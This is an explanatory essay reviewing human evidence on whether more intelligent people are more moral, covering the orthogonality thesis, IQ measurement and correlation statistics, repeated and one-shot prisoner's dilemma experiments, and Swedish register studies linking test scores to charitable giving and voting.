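# Are More Intelligent People More Moral? The Human Evidence and What It Implies for Artificial Minds

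## What is being compared and how it is measured

The question is whether people who score high on intelligence tests also treat others better, reason better about right and wrong, or hold better values than people who score low. Psychologists have studied this for decades, and economists and criminologists have taken it up as well. *Intelligence and Moral Development* (2025), a historical review, goes back to a paper from 1941. Researchers have meant several different things by both "intelligence" and "morality".

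Some of the current interest in this question comes from artificial intelligence (AI). If more intelligent people were reliably more moral, one might hope the same of machines, and making them more capable would partly make them safe. Many people seem to expect this. Myers and Everett, in *Is an Intelligent Machine a Moral Machine?*, asked British participants about an imaginary person or AI system, and told them to take "intelligence" to mean only the ability to achieve one's goals, whatever those might be. Participants told that the person or system was highly intelligent still expected more concern for avoiding harm, helping others and being fair than did participants told that its intelligence was low.

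### The orthogonality thesis

The best-known objection to that hope is the orthogonality thesis. In *The Superintelligent Will*, Bostrom (2012) formulated it as the claim that more or less any level of intelligence could in principle go together with more or less any final goal, meaning a goal that an agent pursues for its own sake. He pictures intelligence and goals as perpendicular axes of a graph, so that an agent's position on one does not determine its position on the other. By intelligence he means "skill at prediction, planning, and means-ends reasoning in general". Such skill can serve even goals that seem absurd to humans, such as counting the grains of sand on an island or making as many paperclips as possible.

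The philosopher Stuart Armstrong defends a narrower version of the thesis in *General Purpose Intelligence*. He concedes that the thesis is false if taken literally, because some goals refer to the agent's own intelligence. An agent that wants above all to be stupid, for example, will not stay intelligent for long. He excludes such goals, along with goals so complex that merely consulting them would cripple the agent, and claims that highly intelligent agents can exist with more or less any other final goal. He is more cautious about the systems that people could actually build, and argues only that high intelligence puts extremely little constraint on what their goals could be. In a note to an online draft of the paper, he described his target as the instinct that "if the AI were so smart, it would figure out the right morality".

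All of these claims are about what is possible, not about how often intelligence and good goals occur together in any actual population. Taller people tend to be heavier, but tall, thin people still exist. Likewise, finding a correlation between intelligence and morality among humans would not refute the orthogonality thesis, and finding none would not establish it. Myers and Everett similarly point out that more capable AI models could in practice turn out better aligned with human values even if the thesis is true. Bostrom also thinks that human minds form a small and fairly tight cluster within the space of possible minds, which is a reason to be cautious about generalising from them.

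Some philosophers reject the separation. Socrates held that nobody does wrong knowingly, and some modern philosophers hold that anyone who fully grasps a moral reason must be at least somewhat motivated to act on it. Bostrom replies that the thesis could be true even if they are right, since an agent might plan superbly and still lack whatever ability is needed to grasp moral facts. Much of this disagreement depends on how "intelligence" is defined. Anyone who includes moral insight will find the thesis obviously wrong, but Bostrom's definition leaves it out, and so do psychologists' intelligence tests.

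### What intelligence tests measure

Psychologists have never agreed on a definition of intelligence, as *Intelligence and Moral Development* acknowledges, but they agree more on how to measure it. Frisell's (2012) doctoral thesis, *Violent Crime*, traces the method to Charles Spearman, who noticed in the early 1900s that students who did well in one school subject tended to do well in the others. Spearman concluded that a single common factor explained the pattern. Psychologists call this factor general intelligence, or g, and an IQ score is an estimate of it. They estimate g by giving people a varied set of tests and working out statistically what the results have in common. g can account for up to half of the variation in scores on the individual tests.

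Psychologists also distinguish abilities narrower than g. Fluid intelligence is the ability to solve new problems by reasoning, such as finding the next shape in an unfamiliar pattern. Crystallized intelligence consists of acquired abilities such as vocabulary and general knowledge. People who score high on one tend to score high on the other, but a study's result can still depend on which one it measures. Vocabulary scores partly reflect schooling, which might itself shape a person's conduct or attitudes. So if conduct or attitudes are related to vocabulary scores but not to scores on pattern puzzles, education may explain the relation.

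Differences between people on these tests are measured in standard deviations (SD), a unit based on how widely scores spread around the average. The IQ scale has an average of 100 and an SD of 15 points, so a person with an IQ of 130 is 2 SD above average, higher than about 98% of people. An IQ score ranks a person among humans and doesn't measure an absolute amount of intelligence. IQ is also narrower than the general skill at reaching goals that Bostrom has in mind. The two are probably related, since, according to Frisell, intelligence scores strongly predict school results, income and job performance.

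### What studies count as moral

Studies of intelligence and morality use at least five kinds of outcome, and it is easy to slide from one to another without noticing.

Some studies record behaviour. Economists watch whether people cooperate, share money or cheat in games with real payments, and criminologists count convictions. Psychologists use the term prosocial behaviour for acts that benefit other people or society, often with some personal sacrifice. Other studies examine moral reasoning, or how a person reaches a judgement about a dilemma. The Defining Issues Test, for example, is a questionnaire that scores how far someone relies on principles when judging dilemmas. In surveys of values, people state what they consider important or wrong. Attitude surveys cover matters such as how far people trust strangers or how they feel about minorities. Personality questionnaires measure lasting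 traits such as callousness or a readiness to manipulate others.

These outcomes don't necessarily agree. A person can analyse a moral dilemma well and still cheat on a tax return, or give generously without being able to explain why. Each measure also has its own limits. Court records include only the offences that were detected, and questionnaires about values are accurate only if people know their own values and report them honestly.

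Myers and Everett draw a distinction that applies to all five. Moral competence is knowing moral norms and being able to predict and explain what is right or wrong. Moral motivation is caring about acting rightly and about the people affected. In their example, it takes some understanding to see that kicking a dog will hurt it, that the dog does not want this and that most people would condemn it, but a person could understand all of this and feel no reluctance to kick the dog. People with psychopathy, some of whom are highly intelligent, are the standard human case. They may know moral norms quite well without feeling motivated to follow them.

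Intelligence should help with moral competence almost by definition, since predicting consequences and explaining a judgement are reasoning tasks. We would therefore expect people with high IQs to do somewhat better on tests of moral reasoning, and such a result would be little evidence that they are better people. Whether they are more motivated to act morally is a harder and more interesting question. Personality questionnaires come closest to measuring motivation, but they rely on self-report. Behaviour is ambiguous evidence of motivation, because a player who cooperates with the same partner round after round may care about the partner or may only expect retaliation for defecting.

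### How to read a correlation

Most of the evidence is reported as a correlation, written r, which shows how closely two measures rise and fall together on a scale from -1 to 1. At 0 they have no linear relation, and at 1 either one predicts the other perfectly. In 1988 the psychologist Jacob Cohen published guidelines that classify an r of 0.10 as small, 0.30 as medium and 0.50 as large. *Effect size guidelines for individual differences researchers* argues that Cohen based these labels mainly on impression rather than a systematic analysis of data, so it helps to work out what a given r means.

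Take a correlation of 0.20 between IQ and some desirable trait, say generosity, and suppose that both follow the usual bell curve.

- Squaring r gives the share of the variation in generosity that goes along with IQ (statisticians say that IQ "accounts for" it, which does not mean that IQ causes it). Here it is 0.20 × 0.20 = 0.04, or 4%. The other 96% goes with other things.
- Multiplying r by a person's distance from the average on one measure gives the best guess for the other. For someone with an IQ of 130, 2 SD above average, the best guess is 0.20 × 2 = 0.4 SD above average in generosity. That is more generous than about 66% of people.
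- If one picks two people at random, the cleverer of the two is also the more generous about 56% of the time, where a coin toss would give 50%. Liu, Carlson and Kelley (2019) describe this way of reading a correlation, which comes from Dunlap. The formula is ½ + arcsin(r)/π.

At r = 0.10 the last figure drops to 53%, and at r = 0.50 it is still only 67%.

These numbers describe the same relation, but the 4% makes it sound negligible. Funder and Ozer, in *Evaluating Effect Size in Psychological Research*, consider squaring r misleading and argue that even an r of 0.05, which is very small for explaining single events, could have consequences before very long. A slight tendency to keep promises could add up over thousands of promises or a population of millions. But an r of 0.20 is nearly useless for judging one individual. On the same assumptions, about a third of people with an IQ of 130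 would be less generous than the average person.

Armstrong opens his paper with a list of scientists whose characters ranged from very humanitarian (Darwin) to vindictive (Newton), and takes it as a hint that high intelligence has no strong effect on ethics. The list is evidence against a very strong relation. But there would still be many vindictive geniuses if the correlation were 0.20, so a few cases can't distinguish a modest relation from none.

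### Confounding and comparisons within families

Even if people with higher IQs behave better on average, intelligence may not be the cause. The causation could run the other way. Frisell mentions the argument that children with conduct problems score lower because they miss school or make less effort during the test. Or a third factor could influence both, which statisticians call confounding. For instance, well-off parents might raise children who score higher and who also have less reason to steal. Researchers can adjust for confounders they have measured, such as parental income, but they cannot adjust directly for those they haven't measured.

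Comparing siblings avoids part of this problem. Brothers who grew up together had the same parents and much the same home. If the brother with the higher score also tends to behave better, family income cannot explain the difference, because it was the same for both. The comparison removes the influence of everything siblings share, including unidentified factors. Ordinary siblings and fraternal twins share only about half of the genetic variation, so some genetic confounding remains. Identical twins share essentially all of it, and *Generalizability and effect measure modification in sibling comparison studies* describes comparisons restricted to them as a complete control for heritable genetic factors. However, sibling comparisons leave out people without siblings, and twins may not be typical of everyone else.

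Frisell showed that a sibling comparison can increase bias as well as reduce it. For example, one of two brothers might have had a head injury that lowered both his test score and his self-control. The injury would confound the comparison even though the brothers share a family background. Pairs with a large gap in scores contribute most to the estimate, and they are also the pairs in which something like this is most likely to have happened to only one brother. The comparison reduces bias when siblings are more alike in the confounder than in the other causes of their test scores, and increases it when they are less alike in the confounder.

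Measurement error works in the opposite direction and can make a real effect look like a family effect. Every test score contains some luck. Subtracting one brother's score from the other's removes much of the true ability they have in common but none of the luck, so luck makes up a larger part of the difference than of either score. In the simplest case, with no confounding, the share of a true effect that survives a sibling comparison is

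1 − (1 − reliability) / (1 − sibling correlation),

where reliability is the proportion of the variation in scores that reflects real differences, and the sibling correlation is the one between their measured scores. With a reliability of 0.9, an ordinary comparison of unrelated people keeps 90% of the effect. A comparison of brothers whose scores correlate at 0.5 keeps 80%, and a comparison of identical twins whose scores correlate at 0.8 keeps only half. A reliability of 0.9 is a good one, too. Frisell puts that of the test taken by Swedish conscripts at between 0.8 and 0.9.

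Gustavson, Torvik and colleagues (2024), in *Familial confounding or measurement error?*, estimated how often researchers would mistake the effects of measurement error for family confounding. They simulated data in which the effect was entirely causal and family background confounded nothing. With 2,000 sibling pairs, a reliability of 0.7 and a sibling correlation of 0.4, about 90% of the simulated samples would have led a researcher using the conventional 5% significance threshold to conclude wrongly that family factors played a role. An association that shrinks within families is therefore weaker evidence of confounding than it looks, unless the researchers have allowed for measurement error. An association that persists within families has passed a demanding check, although a cause that siblings don't share could still explain it.

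### Why student samples can mislead

Psychologists often recruit university students because they are easy to reach. *Intelligence and Moral Development* lists participant selection among the problems in many earlier studies. Students are an especially problematic sample for this question because universities select them partly for intelligence.

As a result, their scores lie close together, and with few low scorers to compare with the high scorers, a real relation is hard to see. Statisticians call this narrow spread range restriction, and *Standardized or simple effect size* lists it among the things that distort effect sizes. If students' IQs spread only 60% as widely as those of the whole population, a correlation of 0.20 shrinks to about 0.12. A researcher would then need more than 500 participants, instead of about 200, for an 80% chance of detecting it. A null result from 100 undergraduates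 is therefore almost no evidence against a relation.

Selection can also create a relation that does not exist outside the university, or reverse one that does. Suppose that a university admits applicants who are either very bright or very diligent, and that diligent people tend to be more honest. Most of the less bright students will have been admitted for their diligence, so the less intelligent students at the university will look more honest, even if intelligence and honesty are unrelated in the general population. Frisell describes the general mechanism, in which two traits that both help a person enter a sample become negatively associated within it. Adding more students from the same university would not remove this association.

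## Cooperation in repeated and one-shot games

In the prisoner's dilemma, two players decide at the same time whether to cooperate or defect. Each earns more by defecting, whatever the other does, but both earn more when both cooperate than when both defect. A player who cooperates in a single game therefore gives up some earnings. If the two play repeatedly, cooperating may earn a player more overall, because a cheated partner can retaliate in later rounds. Intelligent players might therefore cooperate more because they care more about their partner, or because they better understand which choices earn them more.

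Proto, Rustichini and Sofianos (2016), in *Intelligence, Personality and Gains from Cooperation in Repeated Interactions*, ran the most thorough experiments on this, with students playing for small amounts of money. The *Journal of Political Economy* published the paper in 2019. A player's points in each round depended on both choices:

| | Partner cooperates | Partner defects |
|---|---|---|
| **Player cooperates** | 48 | 12 |
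| **Player defects** | 50 | 25 |

Each point was worth 0.4 pence, so defecting on a cooperative partner gained a player less than a penny.

### When cooperation can pay

After every round, a random draw decided whether the pair would play another, with continuation probability δ. Suppose both players plan to play grim trigger, which means cooperating until the other defects and then defecting for the rest of the match. Let T be the payoff for defecting on a cooperator (50), R the payoff for mutual cooperation (48) and P the payoff for mutual defection (25).

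- A player who keeps cooperating expects R + δR + δ²R + …, which adds up to R/(1 − δ).
- A player who defects gets T once and then P in every later round, because the partner stops cooperating. That comes to T + δP/(1 − δ).
- Cooperating is at least as good if R/(1 − δ) ≥ T + δP/(1 − δ). Multiplying by 1 − δ and rearranging gives δ ≥ (T − R)/(T − P).

For these payoffs the threshold is (50 − 48)/(50 − 25) = 0.08, so even two entirely selfish players could sustain cooperation if there were at least an 8% chance of another round. The threshold is this low because a player who defects gains 2 points once and then loses 23 points in every later round.

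Above the threshold, cooperation can last once both players expect it, but constant defection is also stable. This is true at any continuation probability, because neither player can gain by being the only one to cooperate. A player with a new partner therefore has to guess whether that partner will cooperate, and the loss from a wrong guess depends on how long the match is likely to last.

At δ = 0.75, a match lasts four rounds on average. Against a partner who plays grim trigger, grim trigger earns 192 points and constant defection earns 125. Against a constant defector, grim trigger earns 87 and constant defection earns 100. Choosing grim trigger over constant defection therefore gains a player 67 points in the first case and loses 13 in the second, so it has the higher expected payoff if at least 16% of partners play it too. At δ = 0.5, a match lasts only two rounds on average. The gain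 falls to 21 points, the loss stays at 13, and the required share of partners rises to 38%.

Dal Bó and Fréchette (2011), whose design Proto and colleagues copied, found that students learned to cooperate when δ was 0.75 but not when it was 0.5, even though both values are far above 0.08.

### Groups sorted by test score

The main experiment took place at the University of Warwick over two days. On the first day, students took a 30-item version of Raven's matrices, a test of fluid intelligence in which they complete visual patterns. The researchers split the students at the median score and invited the two halves to separate sessions. They did not reveal how they had formed the groups, and of the about 100 participants they later asked, only one or two guessed that intelligence played a role.

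Of the 130 participants, 66 played in four higher-scoring sessions and 64 in four lower-scoring ones. On average, the higher-scoring students had solved 20 of the 30 puzzles and the others 14. The groups were similar in age, sex and personality. Students played one match after another with randomly chosen partners from their own session, at δ = 0.75, for 30 or 45 minutes.

Cooperation rates in the higher-scoring and lower-scoring groups did not differ significantly for roughly the first 20 rounds, but then they diverged. By the end, Proto and colleagues observed cooperation in 80–90% of choices in the higher-scoring groups and about 40% in the lower-scoring ones. In an earlier version of the work, *Higher Intelligence Groups Have Higher Cooperation Rates in the Repeated Prisoner’s Dilemma* (Proto, Rustichini and Sofianos, 2014), the odds of cooperating rose by 1.7% per round in the higher-scoring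 groups and fell by about 0.5% per round in the lower-scoring ones.

This difference is large, but some of it may come from practice. The higher-scoring groups chose faster and played an average of 116 rounds, compared with 83 for the lower-scoring groups. A substantial gap remained when the researchers compared the groups after equal numbers of rounds. Players in the same session also influence one another, so 130 people in eight sessions are not 130 independent observations. The pattern still appeared in all four pairs of sessions, though less clearly in one where a slow participant held up play.

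The "lower-scoring" players scored low only relative to other students at a selective university, so the experiment can't show how people with very low scores would play.

Proto and colleagues then repeated the experiment with 110 other students and a continuation probability of 0.5. Cooperation stayed low in both kinds of group, except in one of the four higher-scoring sessions, where it rose over time. The researchers treat that session as an anomaly, and without it the two kinds of group look similar. Excluding a session because of its result is somewhat questionable, but even with it included, high scores did not guarantee cooperation.

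In the 2014 version, which had only 60 participants at this continuation probability, the lower-scoring groups cooperated somewhat more. Proto and colleagues found that when students knew nothing about their scores, the lower-scoring group cooperated 16.3% of the time over the first 20 rounds and the higher-scoring group 11.9%, a difference that just missed statistical significance. Some of the lower-scoring students kept cooperating after their partners defected.

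Higher scorers did not cooperate more than lower scorers when cooperation paid less, or in the first few rounds, before they knew how others behaved. If intelligence made people kinder, we would expect more cooperation in at least one of these cases. The early rounds are the better test, since even a kind person may stop cooperating with partners who keep defecting.

### Strategies and slips

Proto and colleagues estimated which mix of six simple strategies best fitted the students' choices, allowing for occasional mistakes. In the 2014 estimates, about a third of players in both the higher-scoring and lower-scoring groups started out with a strategy of always defecting. By the last five matches at δ = 0.75, the estimated share was 4% in the higher-scoring groups and 44% in the lower-scoring ones. Nearly all the others used conditionally cooperative strategies such as grim trigger or tit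 for tat, which starts by cooperating and then copies the partner's previous move.

Constant defectors in the lower-scoring groups could have earned about a quarter more by cooperating conditionally, even with the partners they had. Given how the rest of their group played, Proto and colleagues estimated that constant defection earned about 29 points per round and conditional cooperation about 36. The researchers could see everyone's choices, but each player saw only their own matches and so had less information for choosing a strategy.

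At δ = 0.5, constant defection was the best strategy in the lower-scoring groups, and an estimated 77% of players used it. In the higher-scoring groups, constant defection earned about the same as conditional cooperation, and 60% used it. So students in both kinds of group mostly played well when defecting was a good choice, and the higher scorers did much better when it wasn't.

Besides using poorer strategies, lower-scoring students more often defected after a round in which both players had cooperated. The researchers counted this as an error because none of the strategies they identified made defecting the better choice at that point. Across the experiments at δ = 0.75, students made this error about 2.5% of the time.

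Proto and colleagues relate these errors to goal neglect, which psychologists observe in simple laboratory tasks. In one task, people read out letters from one side of a screen until a sign tells them to switch sides. Some fail to switch even though they can state the rule correctly, and this is more common among people with lower test scores. Similarly, a student might know that cooperating earns more overall and still take the extra 2 points.

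Rare slips can do a lot of damage because partners retaliate. If each player defects after 1% of mutually cooperative rounds, cooperation will break down in about 6% of four-round matches that start with mutual cooperation. At 5%, it will break down in about 26%. Each breakdown also gives the partner a reason to be warier in the next match, so a small difference in how often individuals slip can become a large difference in cooperation between groups.

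Higher-scoring students punished a partner's defection by defecting in return at least as often as lower-scoring students did. The higher-scoring students also took longer to decide to defect than to cooperate, by about two seconds in the 2014 version, which suggests that cooperation had become their default. Lower-scoring students showed no such difference.

Two further games helped to isolate the cause. In a stag hunt, both players earn 48 points if both choose "stag", and a player who chooses "hare" earns 25 whatever the other does. Once both are choosing stag, neither is tempted to switch, because switching would immediately lose them 23 points. Higher- and lower-scoring groups did equally well at this game. The researchers then designed a game in which a compromise gave each player 48 points, but a player could grab 52 at the other's expense. The higher-scoring groups again did better.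 So their advantage appeared when players had to give up a small immediate gain to protect a larger later one. If they had simply liked working together more, they would probably have done better in the stag hunt too, although cooperation there may have been too easy for any difference to show.

### Agreeableness, conscientiousness and stated motives

Proto and colleagues also used questionnaires to sort students by personality. At δ = 0.75, they tested agreeableness, which includes altruism and trust, with 114 students, and conscientiousness, which includes self-discipline and caution, with 122.

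Agreeable groups cooperated more from the first round, by roughly 10 percentage points, but most of the difference faded as students gained experience. Conscientious groups cooperated less, which the researchers traced to cautiousness. Opening with cooperation risks earning 12 points instead of 25 in that round, and cautious people seem to have avoided the risk.

Agreeableness affected cooperation from the start, before participants had learned anything about their partners, as expected if a warm attitude to other people makes someone cooperate. The effect of intelligence was absent at the start and grew with experience, which suggests that intelligent people are not inherently more cooperative but learn faster from what happens to them. PolicyBristol's *How clever people help societies work together better* gives the same interpretation for general readers.

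The researchers also asked some of the students why they cooperated. Higher and lower scorers did not differ significantly in how much they agreed that cooperating felt like the right thing to do or made them feel nice. These answers don't support the idea that the higher scorers were kinder, but they are self-reports from only part of the sample, so they can't rule out a small difference in motive. The experiments provide little other direct evidence on motives.

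### Mixed groups

People usually mix with others whose test scores differ from their own, and the more intelligent might exploit the rest. Proto and colleagues first tested this with 110 Warwick students in mixed sessions and found no sign of exploitation. Cooperation rose among both higher and lower scorers, and their earnings converged towards the end. Students in separate sessions for lower scorers cooperated about 14 percentage points less than students in the mixed sessions.

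*Intelligence, Errors and Cooperation in Repeated Interactions* (Proto, Rustichini and Sofianos, 2022) followed this up with 214 participants in Heidelberg. About half played in groups separated by score and half in mixed groups. The continuation probability was again 0.75. Estimated IQs ranged from 76 to 106 among the lower scorers and from 102 to 127 among the higher scorers.

Over the first 20 matches, the separate lower-scoring groups cooperated about 22% less than the mixed groups and earned 5.6 fewer points per round. The separate higher-scoring groups cooperated about 10% more than the mixed groups and earned 2.5 more points. After that, the higher-scoring groups' advantage over the mixed groups disappeared, but the lower-scoring groups' disadvantage persisted. Average cooperation and earnings were higher with mixing, which benefited lower scorers but reduced higher scorers' earnings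 early on.

In Heidelberg, unlike in Warwick, cooperation also rose in the separate lower-scoring groups, though more slowly and not as far as in the higher-scoring groups. A gap between the groups appeared in both countries, but the decline in cooperation among lower scorers may have been specific to the Warwick sessions.

Higher scorers were significantly less likely to cooperate after a partner defected on them when they played in mixed groups than when they played with other higher scorers. Proto and colleagues explain this with a model in which players sometimes make mistakes carrying out their strategies. In the model, harsh strategies do better relative to forgiving ones when mistakes are more common. Being strict with error-prone partners may teach them to cooperate, and the lower scorers did end up better off. But we would expect this strictness from players protecting their own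 earnings, so concern for their partners isn't needed to explain it.

*Intelligence Disclosure and Cooperation in Repeated Interactions*, by Lambrecht, Proto and colleagues, found that cooperation in the prisoner's dilemma fell markedly when the experimenters told players both their own and their partner's cognitive ability. It fell because the more intelligent players cooperated less once they knew that their partner was of lower ability. Lambrecht and colleagues interpret this as a loss of trust. The higher scorers' cooperation depended on what they expected in return.

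### Comparing universities

Before these experiments, the main evidence that intelligent groups cooperate more came from comparing universities. *Are smarter groups more cooperative?* (Jones, 2008) collected repeated prisoner's dilemma experiments run with American students between 1959 and 2003 (36 studies, according to the 2017 blog post *Trump, Paris, and the repeated prisoners' dilemma*). Jones did not have the participants' own test scores, so he used each university's average score on the SAT, an admissions test. He found that students cooperated 5–8% more often for every 100 points of that average. According to an earlier draft excerpted on Econlib, students at the best universities cooperated about 15% more often than typical students.

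The relation survived several robustness checks, but it is a relation between universities, so it doesn't show that the students with higher scores were the ones who cooperated. As Proto and colleagues point out, students at these universities differed in many other ways, any of which could be correlated with cooperation. Selective universities might have richer students, for example, or students who are more likely to know one another. In that case cooperation could rise with a university's average score even if scores and cooperation were unrelated within every university.

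Cooperative partners encourage each other, so differences between groups can be much larger than differences between the individuals in them. The sorted and mixed sessions at Warwick show how much a player's cooperation depends on their partners. Even if individual intelligence did cause the differences that Jones found, his 5–8% would not be an estimate of how much more cooperative one person becomes with a higher score.

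Some older experiments used the players' own test scores. Terhune (1974) had pairs play 150 rounds. The correlation between a pair's average test score and how often both cooperated was only 0.1, which was not statistically significant. Segal and Hershberger (1999) found a correlation of 0.31 in a 100-round game. Their participants were twins who knew they were playing each other, so it is hard to say how far the result extends to strangers.

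Jones attributes his finding to patience and perceptiveness. He argues that people with higher IQs are more likely to work out what game they are playing and to focus on the rewards of long-term cooperation. The Warwick results fit this explanation well, since higher scorers did better specifically in games where taking a small immediate gain risked losing a larger later one.

### Games played once

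In a one-shot prisoner's dilemma with an anonymous stranger, players don't have to fear retaliation. Defecting always earns more than cooperating, yet roughly half of players cooperate. If intelligence makes people kinder, more intelligent players should cooperate more in this game too, but if it mainly helps them see which choice earns more, they should defect more.

The finding stated in the title of *Intelligent people defect more in a one-shot prisoner's dilemma game* is the most direct support for the second prediction. The study's explanation is evolutionary. Our ancestors rarely dealt with anonymous strangers they would never meet again, so the human brain may treat such a game as an ordinary encounter in which reputation matters. More intelligent people are supposedly better at understanding that the laboratory game is different.

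If this explanation is correct, the result doesn't show that intelligent people are less kind. Some lower scorers may have cooperated because they didn't fully understand that there would be no consequences, rather than out of generosity. But the result is hard to reconcile with the idea that higher scorers are kinder.

Related research compares quick decisions with careful ones. According to the social heuristics hypothesis, people learn in everyday life that cooperating usually benefits them, and they cooperate by habit until deliberation shows them that it won't this time. *Cooperation, Fast and Slow* pooled 67 studies, with 17,647 participants, in which experimenters encouraged people to rely on intuition or on deliberation, and the results supported the hypothesis. However, a later meta-analysis excluded one class of these manipulations and found no discernible effect of intuition on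 cooperation. Even a solid effect would have been weak evidence about intelligence, since hurrying people doesn't lower their ability, and intelligent people don't necessarily deliberate more.

The dictator game is a purer measure of generosity. One player receives money and decides how much to give to another, who has no say. *Too Smart to Be Selfish?* (Chen, Chiu, Smith and Yamada, 2013) found that students with higher SAT mathematics scores gave more, but students with higher university grades gave less. Grades depend on effort and ambition as well as ability, so SAT scores are probably the better measure of intelligence. Still, the two measures gave opposite results, so the study is weak support for any general claim about intelligence and generosity.

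The best evidence that more than self-interest is involved comes from a trust game played only once. The first player decides how much to transfer to the second, who then decides how much to send back. According to Proto and colleagues' summary of a study by Burks and colleagues (2009), players with higher IQs transferred more when they moved first, which could have been a self-interested bet on getting something back. But when they moved second, they also sent back more than lower scorers did if the first player had been generous, and less if the first player had not. A selfish second player would keep everything, since there is no later round in which returning money could be rewarded. The higher scorers' returns therefore look like genuine reciprocity, although it left ungenerous partners with less.

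## Charitable giving, voting and honesty

Tax and election records show what people do with their own money and time, whereas players in laboratory games handle small sums and know that researchers will see their choices. In *An inquiry into the relationship between intelligence and prosocial behavior*, Elinder and Erixson (2025) used such records for 1.2 million Swedes. People who had scored higher on an intelligence test in their late teens were more likely, decades later, to give to charity, vote and have an environmentally friendly car.

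### The Swedish registers

Sweden used to require young men to enlist for military service at 18 or 19, and more than 90% of each birth cohort did. As part of enlistment, they took a test of logical, verbal, spatial and technical ability. They had a reason to try hard, because high scorers got more attractive positions. The sample covers almost all Swedish men born between 1951 and 1979, plus about 3,000 women who enlisted voluntarily.

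Elinder and Erixson looked at three outcomes:

- Giving meant at least one gift of 200 kronor (about $20) or more to an approved charity between 2012 and 2015. Charities reported these gifts to the tax agency, so donors did not have to fill in any forms.
- Voting meant turning out for the 2009 European Parliament election.
- Having an eco-friendly car meant that someone in the household owned a car running on ethanol, natural gas, biodiesel or electricity at some point between 2007 and 2015.

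According to Uppsala University's *Intelligence Linked to Behaviors That Benefit Society*, a test score one standard deviation higher went with a 40% higher likelihood of giving to charity, a 31% higher likelihood of voting and a 14% higher likelihood of having an eco-friendly car. These are relative increases, so what they mean in practice depends on how common each behaviour is. In an earlier working paper, Elinder and Erixson reported almost the same relative increases, along with the increases in percentage points. Dividing the percentage-point increase by the relative increase gives the base rate for each behaviour. For giving, an increase of 7.1 points was a 41% increase, so about 17% of men must have given.

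| Outcome for men | Base rate | Relative increase per SD | Increase in percentage points | Equivalent r |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gave to charity | 17% | 40% | 7.1 | 0.19 |
| Voted | 43% | 31% | 12.8 | 0.26 |
| Had an eco-friendly car | 12% | 14% | 1.7 | 0.05 |

The last column shows the increase divided by the standard deviation of the yes-or-no outcome, which is √(p(1 − p)) for a base rate p. By this measure, the relation is modest for giving and voting and very weak for cars. A man with an IQ of 115 had about a 24% chance of making a recorded gift, compared with 17% for the average man.

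Men in the top IQ band (above 126) were more than five times as likely to give to charity as men in the lowest (below 76), and more than three times as likely to vote. Both rates rose at every step of the nine-step scale, so a few unusual men at either end can't explain the result.

The women's results show that relative increases can mislead. Among women, one SD higher intelligence was associated with a 6.8 percentage point increase in giving, about the same as among men. But the relative increase was only 22%, because more of the women gave to begin with. The women's increase for cars was not statistically significant. Women who volunteer for military service are also an unusual group.

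All four parts of the test predicted all three outcomes, but the logical and verbal parts were the strongest predictors. The logical part is the best measure of general intelligence, so schooling that only expanded men's vocabulary would not explain the pattern.

### Comparing twins

Intelligent people may come more often from families that teach their children to give and vote, so Elinder and Erixson compared male twins with each other. In the working paper, the twins' scores differed by at least two steps, or about one standard deviation, in 30% of the pairs.

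The published results, which Petrova (2026) describes in *Intelligence found to predict prosocial behaviors like voting and charitable giving*, cover 5,786 twin pairs. The higher-scoring twin was still more likely to give to charity and to vote. He was also more likely to have an eco-friendly car, but this difference was not statistically significant. It was barely significant in the working paper (p = 0.036), so the evidence for it was never strong.

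In the working paper, which uses a slightly larger set of twins, the increase in giving per SD of test scores fell from 7.6 percentage points in an ordinary comparison to 4.7 between twins. For voting, it fell from 12.9 to 4.8. The relation with test scores therefore shrank by more than a third for giving and by nearly two thirds for voting, which is roughly what Elinder and Erixson mean when they say that background factors explain about half. The remaining relation corresponds to an r of about 0.12 for giving and 0.10 for voting.

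Measurement error could account for part of the drop. If the test had a reliability of 0.9 and the twins' scores correlated at 0.65, a wholly causal effect that appeared as 7.6 points in an ordinary comparison would appear as about 6.0 between twins. Elinder and Erixson report that correcting for measurement error left their results nearly unchanged, a smaller correction than this calculation suggests. The true effect between twins might be somewhat larger than 4.7 points.

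But twins can also differ in traits other than intelligence, such as persistence or responsibility. Elinder and Erixson could check this to some extent, because psychologists at enlistment had rated each man's emotional stability, sociability, persistence and willingness to take responsibility. When they compared twins and took test scores into account, these ratings did not predict any of the three outcomes. However, they had no measure of empathy, and they couldn't rule out an illness or injury that affected only one twin.

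They also identified twins by their parents and dates of birth, which doesn't separate identical from fraternal pairs, so genetic differences within pairs could still explain part of the result. The title of a study by Hur (2020) states that among Nigerian twins, shared genetic influences entirely explain the relation between cognitive abilities and prosocial behaviour. If intelligence itself made people more prosocial, anything that made one identical twin more intelligent than the other should also make that twin more prosocial, and genes would not explain the whole relation. Hur's finding counts against a direct effect, at least in that population.

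### Education and income

Elinder and Erixson call the link direct, meaning that most of it remains after they adjust for circumstances in adult life. Income does not explain it, which is somewhat surprising for donations, since people with higher scores tend to earn more and so have more to give.

The role of education is less clear. In the working paper, adjusting for education, income, marriage and children barely changed the twin estimates. Petrova reports that education explained part of the relation in the published article, and in the university's statement Erixson calls its role important. But the part that education explains may itself be an indirect effect of intelligence, if intelligence helps people get into university and university makes them more likely to donate.

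But more schooling doesn't always have this effect. Elinder's final report on a 2019 research grant, *Altruism, bequests and charitable giving*, describes a study of a Swedish school reform in the 1950s and 1960s. The reform lengthened primary education and was meant to produce generous, tolerant and socially engaged citizens. As adults, pupils from the new system were no more generous to charities, and no more likely to vote or donate blood, than those from the old one. Primary schooling may affect people differently from a university education.

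### What the records leave out

The tax register recorded 47% of the money given to approved charities. The rest came from bequests, organisations, and small or anonymous gifts. A man who put coins in a collection tin every week or spent his weekends looking after a sick neighbour would count as a non-donor. If less intelligent people more often help in these ways, the registers exaggerate the difference in generosity. Elinder and Erixson acknowledge that less intelligent people might be equally or more prosocial in other ways, such as volunteering.

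*Learning to give* (2026) studied participants in the Wisconsin Longitudinal Study and their siblings using polygenic scores, which add up the small effects of many genetic variants to predict a trait. People whose genes predicted more education were more likely to give to charity, volunteer and donate blood, but not clearly more or less likely to help others informally. This suggests that less educated people don't make up the difference in giving by volunteering, although they might by helping informally. But the score explained only about 2% of the variation in formal prosocial behaviour, and it predicts education rather than measuring intelligence. The education people actually received accounted for much of the score's relation with this behaviour.

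People may also fail to do something useful because it is a nuisance to arrange, rather than because they don't care. Elinder describes a study in which Swedes with higher test scores got vaccinated against COVID-19 sooner and in greater numbers, and the same held between twin brothers. The gap almost disappeared when people received pre-booked appointments instead of having to book their own, so the lower scorers seem to have been mostly willing to get vaccinated but less likely to book an appointment. Vaccination is an imperfect comparison with charity because it also protects the person who receives it. But setting up a monthly donation or finding out about a European election also takes some initiative, so the same explanation could apply.

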